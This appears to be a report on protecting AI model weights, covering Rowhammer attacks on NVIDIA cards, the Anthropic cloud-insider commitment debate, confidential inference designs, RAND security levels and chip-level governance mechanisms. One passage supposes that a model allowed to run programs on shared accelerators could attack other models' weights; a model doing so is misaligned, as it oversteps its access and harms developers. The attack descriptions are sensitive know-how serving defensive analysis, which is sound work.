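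With both products, the chip's designer usually also runs the data centre. This suits Google when it serves its own models, because it doesn't have to trust a separate operator. Customers gain less, because the company vouching for the hardware is the one they are trying to guard against. When an H100 runs in another company's data centre, NVIDIA vouches for the hardware but doesn't operate it. Researchers can also buy an H100 or rent a whole server, as IBM's researchers could, but they have few ways to get physical access to a TPU or Trainium chip. A lack of published attacks on TPUs and Trainium chips is therefore weak evidence that they are secure.

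### Flipping bits in the accelerator's memory

Everything so far concerns an attacker outside the accelerator, but since 2025 researchers have also shown what an attacker can do with permission to run an ordinary program on certain NVIDIA cards. They used an attack called Rowhammer, which exploits the way memory chips store bits as small electric charges in tightly packed rows. Reading one row repeatedly drains a little charge from the rows beside it, and eventually a bit there changes from 1 to 0 or the reverse, without the attacker having to access that row.

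Researchers had been flipping bits in the memory of ordinary processors for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first did so on an accelerator. The attack produced up to eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, which was enough to reduce the accuracy of another user's model by up to 80 per cent. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data and repairs any single flipped bit. Gururaj Saileshwar, who leads the group at the University of Toronto, also worked on the 2018 integrity-tree design.

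Three stronger attacks followed in April 2026. They changed the accelerator's page tables, which determine which parts of memory a program may use. An attacker who controls these tables can read or change any program's data on the accelerator. The attacker may also be able to reach the main processor's memory, depending on the IOMMU, a unit in the host that limits which memory a device can access. GDDRHammer and GeForge could reach that memory only with the IOMMU off, which is the default on many Linux machines. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reached it with the IOMMU on.

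| Attack | Bit flips per memory bank on an RTX A6000 | What the attacker obtained | With error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 2 | Damage to another user's model | Blocked |
| GeForge (April 2026) | 2.2 | Control of the host, if its IOMMU was off | Blocked |
| GPUBreach (April 2026) | 5.6 | Other programs' data, including model weights, and control of the host | Blocked |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | 94.8 | Control of the host, if its IOMMU was off | Blocked |
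| GPUThor (August 2026) | 14,311 | Control of the host | Control of the host |

The number of bit flips varies widely between cards. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge produced 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on the A6000. Tom's Hardware says the researchers tested 25 cards with GDDR6, the type of memory in the A6000, and found most of them vulnerable.

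Unlike the metadata leaks in the H100 study, GPUBreach obtained model weights. The attacker and the victim took turns using the same card, and the attack required neither physical access nor breaking encryption. Error correction would have stopped it, but Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with error correction turned off. Turning it on can slow these cards by up to 10 per cent and uses about 6 per cent of their memory.

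*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated error correction as well. It showed how to concentrate many more accesses on the rows that matter without triggering the memory's own defence. With error correction off, the attack flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte across the four workstation cards tested, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. On the A6000, the whole attack took 1.1 minutes, compared with almost 22 hours using the 2025 method.

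With so many flips, some fall close together. The error correction on these cards can repair one wrong bit in a small block of data and can detect two. Three wrong bits can produce the same check result as a single error elsewhere in the block. The card then changes a fourth bit that was correct, reports a successful repair and continues with corrupted data. When the card detects two wrong bits, it shuts down running programs, but only after about 10 milliseconds, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time.

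Lin and colleagues used both effects to take control of the host with error correction on. They showed this only on the A6000, because the company that rented them the other three cards did not let them turn error correction on. The attack took about four days of preparation on the card being attacked and then less than two minutes to run. In tests on four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that the card could detect but not repair, and one that it repaired wrongly. The wrong repair was more useful to an attacker because it worked with the IOMMU on. An attacker who only wanted to cause disruption could crash the card about once an hour. Within 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective.

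The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August advising customers to use error correction together with the IOMMU, watch for unusual numbers of corrected errors, and restrict untrusted programs. The researchers plan to release their code on 15 November, and they say a complete fix needs new hardware. The authentication codes used with an integrity tree would be one such fix, since they detect any change to a block however many bits are wrong.

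None of these attacks has worked on the accelerators that run frontier models. The H100 and its successors use HBM, and Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the one HBM card they tested, an A30 with an older version of that memory. They also found none on newer cards with GDDR6, and other researchers could not compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. But one older card is weak evidence about current HBM accelerators, and Olgun and colleagues had flipped bits in an HBM2 chip on a test bench in 2023, so HBM isn't immune in principle. The number of flips that researchers could produce on an A6000 also rose about 7,000-fold in just over a year. Developers with HBM accelerators have no reason to panic, but they shouldn't assume that future attacks will fail too.

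In the confidential mode that Gu and colleagues tested, the whole accelerator belongs to one virtual machine, so an outsider could not run a program alongside the victim's. A model might still do so if its developer lets it write and run programs on the same kind of card that holds other models' weights. The simplest precaution is to run such programs on separate machines.

### How far NVIDIA has got, and who pays

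The H100 has several features that the advocate in the LessWrong thread wanted: signed start-up code, chip-specific keys, remote attestation, and encryption of most PCIe traffic. Its session keys still pass through NVIDIA's driver in the virtual machine. It doesn't encrypt links between accelerators. Its memory has no cryptographic protection either, although putting the memory inside the chip package partly makes up for that.

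NVIDIA's confidential computing is already useful against a remote intruder who has taken over the host's operating system, or an administrator who never touches the hardware, and its overhead of 4 to 8 per cent is reasonable. It is weak against someone who can open the server, because it is only about as strong as the main processor's memory encryption. Nobody has published enough evidence to judge how well it would resist a state willing to take accelerators apart. The encrypted links are perhaps one or two chip generations from meeting the advocate's standard, if Blackwell and Rubin deliver what NVIDIA promised. Nothing NVIDIA has announced would let outsiders verify the closed software and firmware.

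Ordinary customers have paid for most of this progress. NVIDIA filed its first patents on confidential computing in 2021, before securing frontier model weights was a common concern. Hospitals and banks want to use rented accelerators without exposing their records, and Meta runs its private service for WhatsApp on NVIDIA's confidential computing. These customers share several needs with AI developers, including attestation, an encrypted PCIe link and little loss of speed. NVIDIA would probably keep improving those features even if nobody worried about AI catastrophe.

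Demand is weaker for protection that is slow or hard for customers to notice. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted to save time, and cloud companies turned off error correction that would have stopped GPUBreach. When the GPUBreach team reported that the attack could steal weights and take over a server, Google paid a $600 bounty. A hospital also has little reason to pay for protection against an intelligence service that opens chips in a laboratory, or for firmware that independent researchers can read. An AI developer that wants those things will have to ask for them itself, and it may be one of the few customers large enough for NVIDIA to listen to.

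## Protecting weights from the company that runs the data centre

AI developers rent much of their computing power, so copies of their weights are stored in data centres that other companies own and guard. The cloud company's staff can open any server there, and some cloud companies also build competing models. In 2025 this led to a public argument about whether Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was keeping a security commitment.

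In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the LessWrong writer Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to protect its model weights from corporate espionage teams. Amazon and Google already hosted Claude, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would too. Habryka imagined an executive at one of these companies ordering such a team to get the weights. The team could alter the access logs, or send a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice, and then spend as long as it liked on the hardware. He thought a competent team could read the weights out without much difficulty.

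### What Anthropic had promised

The promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was a set of safeguards for models that could, among other things, help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards required Anthropic to protect the weights against most attackers. In the May 2025 version, these attackers included criminal gangs, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic excluded states that target it specifically, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources.

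A footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic had widened this exclusion on 14 May and called the change minor. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic and Habryka disagreed about whether a cloud company's executive counts as an insider. Karnofsky thought so, and cited a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broader meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while he and others had expected the promise to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the cloud companies had authorized access to the weights.

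The wording supports Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and in explaining the change it referred to the small number of *employees* who might be able to steal a model. Another clause required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's data centre would meet the same standard. Karnofsky later said that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the footnote referred to systems instead. On that narrower reading, an executive without such authorization would not count as a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion would not cover Habryka's scenario.

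### Whether the theft was likely or possible

Habryka thought the theft unlikely. He estimated about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that the theft would be a felony and that the consequences of getting caught would far outweigh the value of the weights.

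Habryka answered with a hypothetical case in which 30 per cent of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best model, stealing the weights raises its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent. The expected gain is then 3 per cent of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1). The theft is profitable on average if getting caught would cost less than 30 per cent of the company's value (0.03 ÷ 0.1). The calculation leaves out the risk of prison for the executives who decide, although Habryka pointed out that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests despite such risks.

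In a related thread, a respondent asked Habryka which attack he had in mind. The respondent believed that the weights ran inside TEEs, that separate hardware released the keys only when needed, and that the sites already had defences against dishonest staff. The cloud companies also ran data centres for the American government's top-secret work. Habryka replied that someone could open a server and read the memory, and that as far as he knew, Claude ran in ordinary data centres as well as any classified ones.

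Another commenter cited Amazon's Nitro system, which gives no employee, however senior, a way to log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Nitro protects against a dishonest administrator, but an attacker using an interposer doesn't need a login. The cheap attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs support Habryka's general point, but they don't prove it for Claude, because Anthropic has not published which chips and protections it uses for its weights at each site.

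Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, first wrote that ASL-3 applied in every cloud deployment without exception. He later told Habryka that the May exclusion addressed his concern. Karnofsky also said that the scenario was out of scope, and offered to press for clearer wording. Anthropic therefore did not consider itself bound to withstand a hostile cloud executive, but the discussion did not settle whether one could succeed. Habryka objected to a promise that seemed to cover more than Anthropic was doing, though he did not think the arrangement especially reckless.

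Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the July version no longer lists attackers or defines an insider. The company says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. One recommendation is that developers under a credible shared safety regime should not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Habryka's scenario would be out of scope by design.

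In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it would not follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite of its RSP as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### A design that does not trust the operator

A developer that wants protection from its cloud company has a published design to work from. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by Anthropic with a security company, assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the server's operating system, the network and the storage. The weights reach the model like this:

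1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The cloud company starts a small program, the loader, inside a TEE and passes it the encrypted weights.
3. The loader sends a key service a signed attestation containing a public key that the TEE has just generated.
4. The key service checks the attestation and returns the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this TEE can read it.
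5. The loader decrypts the weights and runs the model.

The loader is not secret, but it handles the decrypted weights, so a malicious version could leak them. The developer and the cloud company both have to approve its source code, and customers may want to as well if the system protects their data. They then have to check that the program on the server matches the approved code. In a *reproducible build*, each of them compiles the code separately and should get an identical file. They can also use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or rely on a version that an outside group has built and checked. One loader can run many models, so they should not have to repeat this work often.

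The key service must also refuse retired loaders with known flaws, much as phones and consoles refuse old software.

The design can fail because of who runs the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient option, but then the cloud company could use the key. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also get the key by editing one access rule. The developer can instead run the service on its own machine, but has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network. The strictest option is to generate the key inside the TEE and never let it leave. This is difficult with some current TEEs because they have no permanent storage, so the key service would have to run without interruption.

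### Native support or a bridge

The loader usually runs on the server's main processor, but the model runs on an accelerator. With *native support*, the accelerator has its own TEE and can decrypt data and attest to its state. With a *bridge*, the accelerator lacks these features, or the developer doesn't use them, and the main processor's TEE takes exclusive control of it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bridge is "not airtight", because the weights cross the link to the accelerator unencrypted.

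Native support comes in two forms. In the first, the key goes straight to the accelerator, and the main processor only passes along data it can't decrypt. In the second, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own TEE and encrypts them again for the accelerator, as in NVIDIA's H100 system. The last column of this table shows how the physical attacks from earlier sections apply to each design.

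| Design | Where the weights are decrypted | What an operator with tools could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Native, with the key sent to the accelerator | The accelerator | The accelerator's package |
| Native, through the main processor | The main processor's TEE and the accelerator | The package, or the main processor's memory |
| Bridge | The main processor's TEE | The package, the main processor's memory, or the link between them |

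Sending the key straight to the accelerator is close to what the advocate in the LessWrong thread wanted. It also offers the greatest benefit to a developer that distrusts its cloud company, because the cheap interposers that work on server memory would capture only ciphertext.

The design covers inference on a single accelerator, but not training or the links between accelerators. It is also exposed to any flaws in the TEE. For these, Pattern Labs and Anthropic mainly advise watching for newly published vulnerabilities and installing patches promptly, but patches don't stop interposers.

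Habryka took the paper as a sign that existing data centres didn't meet its design. That is a reasonable guess, since few companies publish a design they already use everywhere, but the paper doesn't describe Anthropic's own servers.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic use as a guide, grades security by the attacker it should stop. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team and now runs the research group Palisade, explained the scale in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a talk he gave in February of that year:

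| Level | Attacker the security should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Individuals making random attacks |
| SL2 | Opportunists, such as ransomware gangs and senders of mass phishing emails |
| SL3 | Well-resourced groups without a state behind them |
| SL4 | States making a moderate effort, or a top state with higher priorities elsewhere |
| SL5 | A top state that makes the theft a priority |

RAND's security levels (SLs) are separate from Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), despite the similar names. The attackers covered by ASL-3 in 2025 correspond roughly to SL3, except that ASL-3 excluded insiders, while a commenter on Habryka's post found that RAND made reducing insider threats a key goal of SL3. Another commenter noted that criminals often break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. Excluding insiders may therefore weaken protection against criminals, whom the policy still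 covered.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for security levels SL4 and SL5 where it is available. Under that recommendation, the trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attack, the key to the weights must be created inside the TEE and never leave it, and someone must audit and sign all the code the TEE runs. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts who look for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights. Intel and AMD's server TEEs do not meet the requirement to resist physical attack, and neither does any H100 system that relies on them.

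Ladish said RAND thought the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years, or until 2029 counting from 2024. He did not know whether that was right and hoped it would take less time. He guessed that reaching SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, but he had not estimated this carefully. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Staff and budget are different measures, especially at a company that spends heavily on chips, but the gap suggests that SL5 would cost far more than ordinary security.

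Ladish's "informed guess" in 2024 was that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic was improving quickly, and its security team had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen. In July 2026, Anthropic recommended roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, but it did not promise to reach that level alone. It promised to fund "moonshot R&D for security", including unconventional projects, to defend against the best-resourced attackers. SL5 was apparently still a research goal for Anthropic two years into RAND's five-year timeline.

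### Two views on whether it can be done

Ladish thought companies would need government help to reach SL5 but would not need new basic science. Companies might pay for SL3 and perhaps SL4 for commercial reasons, but one that spent a third of its budget on security would fall behind its competitors, so each had a reason to wait for the others. He wanted governments to contribute money and expertise, though he recognized that their involvement had risks.

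Ladish's examples show why a developer can't protect its weights by securing only itself. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, and Chinese hackers got much of the design by first breaking into less secure suppliers. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group that Ladish described as not far from a gang of teenagers, tricked its way into NVIDIA and took source code and the login details of 71,000 employees. Every attestation from an NVIDIA accelerator depends on keys that NVIDIA controls, so a state that could break into NVIDIA and steal those keys might not need to attack the chip.

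Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepts most of this in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He agrees that companies can't protect everything from a determined state, and that trying might slow their research so much that it defeats the purpose. A research idea fits in one sentence, and employees take such ideas with them when they change jobs. He therefore wants companies to protect the weights of the most important models and stop trying to protect many other secrets.

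Weights are easier to protect because they are large and hardly anyone needs to handle them. Users and most researchers only need the model's answers. Brundage compares weights with nuclear weapons and with the keys of certificate authorities, which governments and companies have guarded successfully for decades while keeping them usable. The comparison with certificate keys fits a backup copy of the weights in a vault better than the weights of a popular model, which are on many servers in many buildings at once.

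A thief could also copy a model without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Brundage thinks people overrate distillation, since the copies he had seen were weaker than the best originals. If distillation improves, weight security will be less useful, but securing weights should still matter for models that have few users or that their developers never release.

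Brundage and Ladish disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Brundage also wants public money for security research, tax credits for chip companies, and shared software designs so that each developer doesn't have to start from scratch. He wrote that, by all accounts, confidential computing did not yet work for production-size models and had not been tested enough. The tests on single H100s suggest that speed is becoming less of an obstacle, but there has still been little outside testing of the security.

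### What guards and network limits can do

Much of Brundage's plan needs no new accelerators. Several people would have to approve any transfer of weights out of the building. Equipment on each cable would let through only certain kinds of data, up to a daily limit. Nobody would approach the chips without others watching.

The limit on outgoing data has to leave room for the model's answers. Suppose a data centre produces a million tokens, or word fragments, per second, at about 4 bytes each. That is 346 gigabytes a day. A trillion-parameter model at 2 bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, so a thief who could use all the outgoing traffic would need less than six days to copy it. Hiding the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic would take about 580 days, or 145 days if they were first compressed to a quarter of their size. The limit works best if the developer also checks that the traffic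 consists of real answers. It doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the guards have to search people as well.

Vetting and monitoring staff reduces the risk from insiders, but AI companies can't simply copy a weapons laboratory's vetting rules. Brundage points out that many essential researchers are not American citizens, so requiring security clearances for everyone would remove people the companies depend on. Anthropic's 2026 plan relies more on surveillance. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing a model once AI can automate research.

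All of these measures depend on someone trustworthy running the building. A cloud company owns the cables, employs the guards and keeps the access logs, so it could get round all of these protections. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had cameras watching all the servers that ran Claude, or any way to confirm that the cameras and logs showed the right machines. A developer could rent a locked area and bring its own guards and cameras, or build its own data centre. Either would be expensive, but perhaps quicker than waiting for a new generation of chips.

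If the developer doesn't control the site, only hardware can stop the operator from reading the memory or links of a running server, or prove remotely that the server is genuine. Developers that guard their own sites still need trusted execution environments (TEEs) to protect against remote intruders, but the case for new physical protection is strongest for developers that rent from a data centre operator.

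## Chips that enforce rules on their owner

A cloud operator that wants to steal a customer's weights has to avoid getting caught. Some researchers want accelerators that would also resist an owner who takes them apart openly, with a government's approval, because they hope to make agreements about AI enforceable. If several countries agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would suspect the others of cheating, and none would want foreign inspectors reading its code. They might instead check compliance with a *hardware-enabled mechanism*, a chip feature that reports on or limits how the chip is used.

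Chips that enforce rules on their owner are harder to secure than Microsoft's Xbox One was, because a state that wanted to escape a treaty could spend billions of dollars breaking them.

### The parts of FlexHEG

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed sealing each accelerator and its memory in an enclosure with a second, smaller processor. This secure processor would monitor all data going in or out and could block it. The design is called "flexible" because the parties to an agreement could later change the rules the processor applies.

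The enclosure has to detect an intruder. One method is to embed a long, winding conductor in the walls and continuously measure its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. A battery powers the sensors when the accelerator is unplugged. If the battery fails, the accelerator has to disable itself, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run down.

Enclosures like this have protected small cryptographic processors for more than twenty years, but accelerators produce far more heat. Petrie and colleagues estimated that a 700-watt chip about the size of an H100, cooled through two centimetres of copper, would run 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure, or 84°C hotter at twice the power. They suggested circulating liquid inside the enclosure and passing the heat out through its wall. They did not know whether a state could defeat the best existing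 enclosures, or how much it would cost to defeat each one.

Once the sensors detect an attack, the accelerator has to stop working before the attacker reaches the secure processor. Petrie and colleagues considered scattering thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a burst of current changes permanently, among the arithmetic circuits. Capacitors would store the energy to trigger them. It was unclear whether an automated focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that edits circuits, could repair the antifuses quickly. Alternatively, a reactive coating could burn the chip. This would require no new circuits but would make manufacturing harder and possibly dangerous.

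The secure processor applies the rules, so rival governments would all have to trust it. Petrie and colleagues wanted its design and software to be public, so that inspectors could compare randomly chosen processors with the published plans. They also suggested using three processors from different manufacturers and deciding by majority vote, so that no single manufacturer could control the result.

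The last main part is the *interlock*, which lets the secure processor monitor the accelerator's work and stop it. To limit the size of a training run, each secure processor would count the arithmetic operations used to produce each result. When its accelerator sent a result to another, it would attach a signed receipt with the count so far. The receiving processor would add up the receipts and stop the work if the total exceeded the limit. Regulators would learn that the training run was under the limit without seeing the model's code or data. But if two results share some earlier work, adding their receipts counts that work twice. Petrie and colleagues listed this among the problems still to solve.

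The interlock also needs reliable information. Manufacturers keep much of an accelerator's design secret, so outsiders might not be able to confirm what it reports about its own instructions and memory. At a minimum, all data entering or leaving the accelerator could pass through the secure processor. Encrypting the traffic between accelerators would take about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power, by a rough estimate that leaves out the checks for tampering.

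An agreed number of parties, such as four out of six, would have to sign any change to the rules. The secure processor might require an update every three months and block the accelerator if none arrived. An owner could always return to a permanently approved minimum set of rules, such as a cap on how many accelerators can work together, so the parties could not tighten the rules without limit.

Keeping the secure processor on a separate chip makes it easier to inspect, but anyone who intercepts accelerators before they go into their enclosures gets unrestricted chips. Manufacturers could prevent this by pairing each accelerator with one secure processor, so that the accelerator works only with that processor.

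Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of FlexHEG was feasible, but unsure whether it could be secure enough without making accelerators much slower or more expensive. In August 2024 they also reported work on a proof of concept that used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements, so even a successful prototype would not show that FlexHEG can withstand attacks by a state.

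### Thousands of small locks

FlexHEG relies heavily on its enclosure. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed putting thousands of small security blocks inside the accelerator chip itself. Each would control a simple but necessary piece of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data to the left or right, and would do it only with a current licence. A block renews its licence in four steps:

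1. The block generates a random number, called a *nonce*, and the owner passes it to the authorizer, perhaps a regulator.
2. The authorizer uses a private key to sign a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits.
4. If the signature is valid, the block increases its usage allowance.

The allowance starts at zero when the power comes on and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero again, the block stops. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

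The random number prevents replay attacks, in which an owner saves an old licence and presents it again. The old licence fails because the block has since generated a new number, which it doesn't match. A million accelerators with 10,000 blocks each would use about 36 trillion numbers in five years if every block used two licences a day. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new one matches any of those is about 1 in 10²⁵.

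An attacker who could make the random number generator repeat its output could still reuse licences. Petrie would therefore combine several sources of randomness, and have some blocks number their licences with a counter in permanent memory instead. In the main design, the chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract, because it needs only the public key to check a signature.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If a laboratory could safely remove one block 99 per cent of the time, its chance of removing 1,000 in a row would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If its success rate per block were 99.9 per cent, that chance would rise to 37 per cent. Redundancy therefore helps much less when the method of attack is nearly perfect.

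This calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. A design mistake repeated in every block could let an attacker past all of them at once, and a single voltage disturbance might affect many blocks. Petrie proposes varying the timing of the checks and mixing several kinds of block, including one that uses no cryptography. Someone would also have to check that a program couldn't avoid the blocks by using only circuits they don't control.

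Petrie's paper describes a design but has no measurements from a manufactured chip, and his size estimate comes from published circuits. The paper doesn't show that engineers could fit thousands of blocks into a fast accelerator without delaying its design, or that a laboratory would find them as hard to remove as he expects. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. Petrie treats defending against a state that attacks openly as a more ambitious goal.

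The scheme also creates new risks outside the chip. A thief with the private key could write unlimited licences, while someone who destroyed every copy of the key could eventually stop every chip. Petrie proposes dividing control of the key among several parties, storing backups in different places and using different keys for different batches. Each time the licences were renewed, about 10 kilobytes would also leave the data centre, which is far too little to leak a large model quickly but more than enough to leak a 32-byte encryption key. Operators that cut their most secure data centres off from outside networks might object to this.

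### What hardware-security researchers left open

Researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed these mechanisms at a workshop in August 2024. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), including Petrie, described the problems they thought remained unsolved. Because Petrie is a co-author, the paper isn't an independent assessment of his proposals, but it is frank about their difficulties.

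Much of the research on tamper resistance concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices, whereas accelerators draw hundreds of watts and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. O'Gara and colleagues wanted researchers to test existing protections on accelerators, including TEEs and the memory that stores keys. These tests may need the cooperation of NVIDIA and other designers. Electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, which helps attackers. As chips grow more complex, security features become harder for attackers to find, but so do hidden backdoors for inspectors.

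One type of enclosure may not need a battery. Small variations in manufacturing give each enclosure slightly different electrical properties, from which the device can derive an encryption key. Drilling into the enclosure changes these properties, so the device can no longer reproduce the key, even if the power was off during the attack. Like the other enclosures, this one would need to be adapted to an accelerator's heat.

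False alarms could make any of these enclosures impractical. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, one false alarm per accelerator every hundred years would mean 1,000 a year, or almost three a day. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 accelerator, the operator would lose $30 million a year, as well as the time spent restarting interrupted training runs. A less sensitive detector would cause fewer interruptions but make it easier for attackers to tamper undetected.

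O'Gara and colleagues also worried about delay, because manufacturers are producing more and more chips without these mechanisms. They therefore particularly valued measures that can be added to existing chips. The strongest protections need new hardware, so a government that wants to act soon may have to accept weaker ones.

### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

American law has so far had a smaller goal, finding out whether exported accelerators have ended up in China. In the most technical approach, a server in a known place sends the accelerator a random challenge, which the accelerator signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the accelerator is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

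Delaying the reply only makes an accelerator look farther away, and a regulator can treat an uncertain location as suspicious. A reply that arrives sooner than expected is a greater danger. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes, so a server that allows for the usual delays may assume that a 10-millisecond reply came from much less than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner with a direct private line could use this to make an accelerator look closer than it is. An owner who extracts the accelerator's signing key could put the key in another device, which would answer from the approved location while the accelerator worked elsewhere.

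Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the bill responded to a congressional report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted NVIDIA chips. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports.

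That mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, including regular audits at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, explains that the Commerce Department would choose among these options, so it might not require audits at all. Rehman objects that the Act's text calls the audits "periodic" without requiring them to be unannounced. An owner with enough warning could bring diverted chips back for the audit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism follows from the quoted wording.

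By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The final text was not yet public, but as Eastland describes it, the measure still allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so companies might be able to comply without a new chip.

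The industry first argued that the technology was not ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* had earlier relayed a claim by two sources that Google's parent company already tracks its own TPUs in a similar way, which lends Foster some support.

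Trade groups also argue that mandatory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and give Chinese competitors more of the market, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for reporting which accelerators a customer has and where they are. The announcement came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate. The software already covered more than 100,000 accelerators, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program that sends data from their servers to NVIDIA. On Blackwell and Rubin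 chips, Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. NVIDIA had not said exactly how it would verify locations during audits.

A smuggler can switch off such software or never install it. But NVIDIA would know that a chip had stopped reporting, and could send an inspector or refuse further sales. This may deter a cloud company that wants to keep buying chips. Neither the software nor the Chip Security Act would stop the missing chips from working. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to check a licence before connecting.

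### Would built-in controls create new weaknesses?

Foster's stricter bill would revive an argument NVIDIA made in August 2025, after China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes him as saying such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

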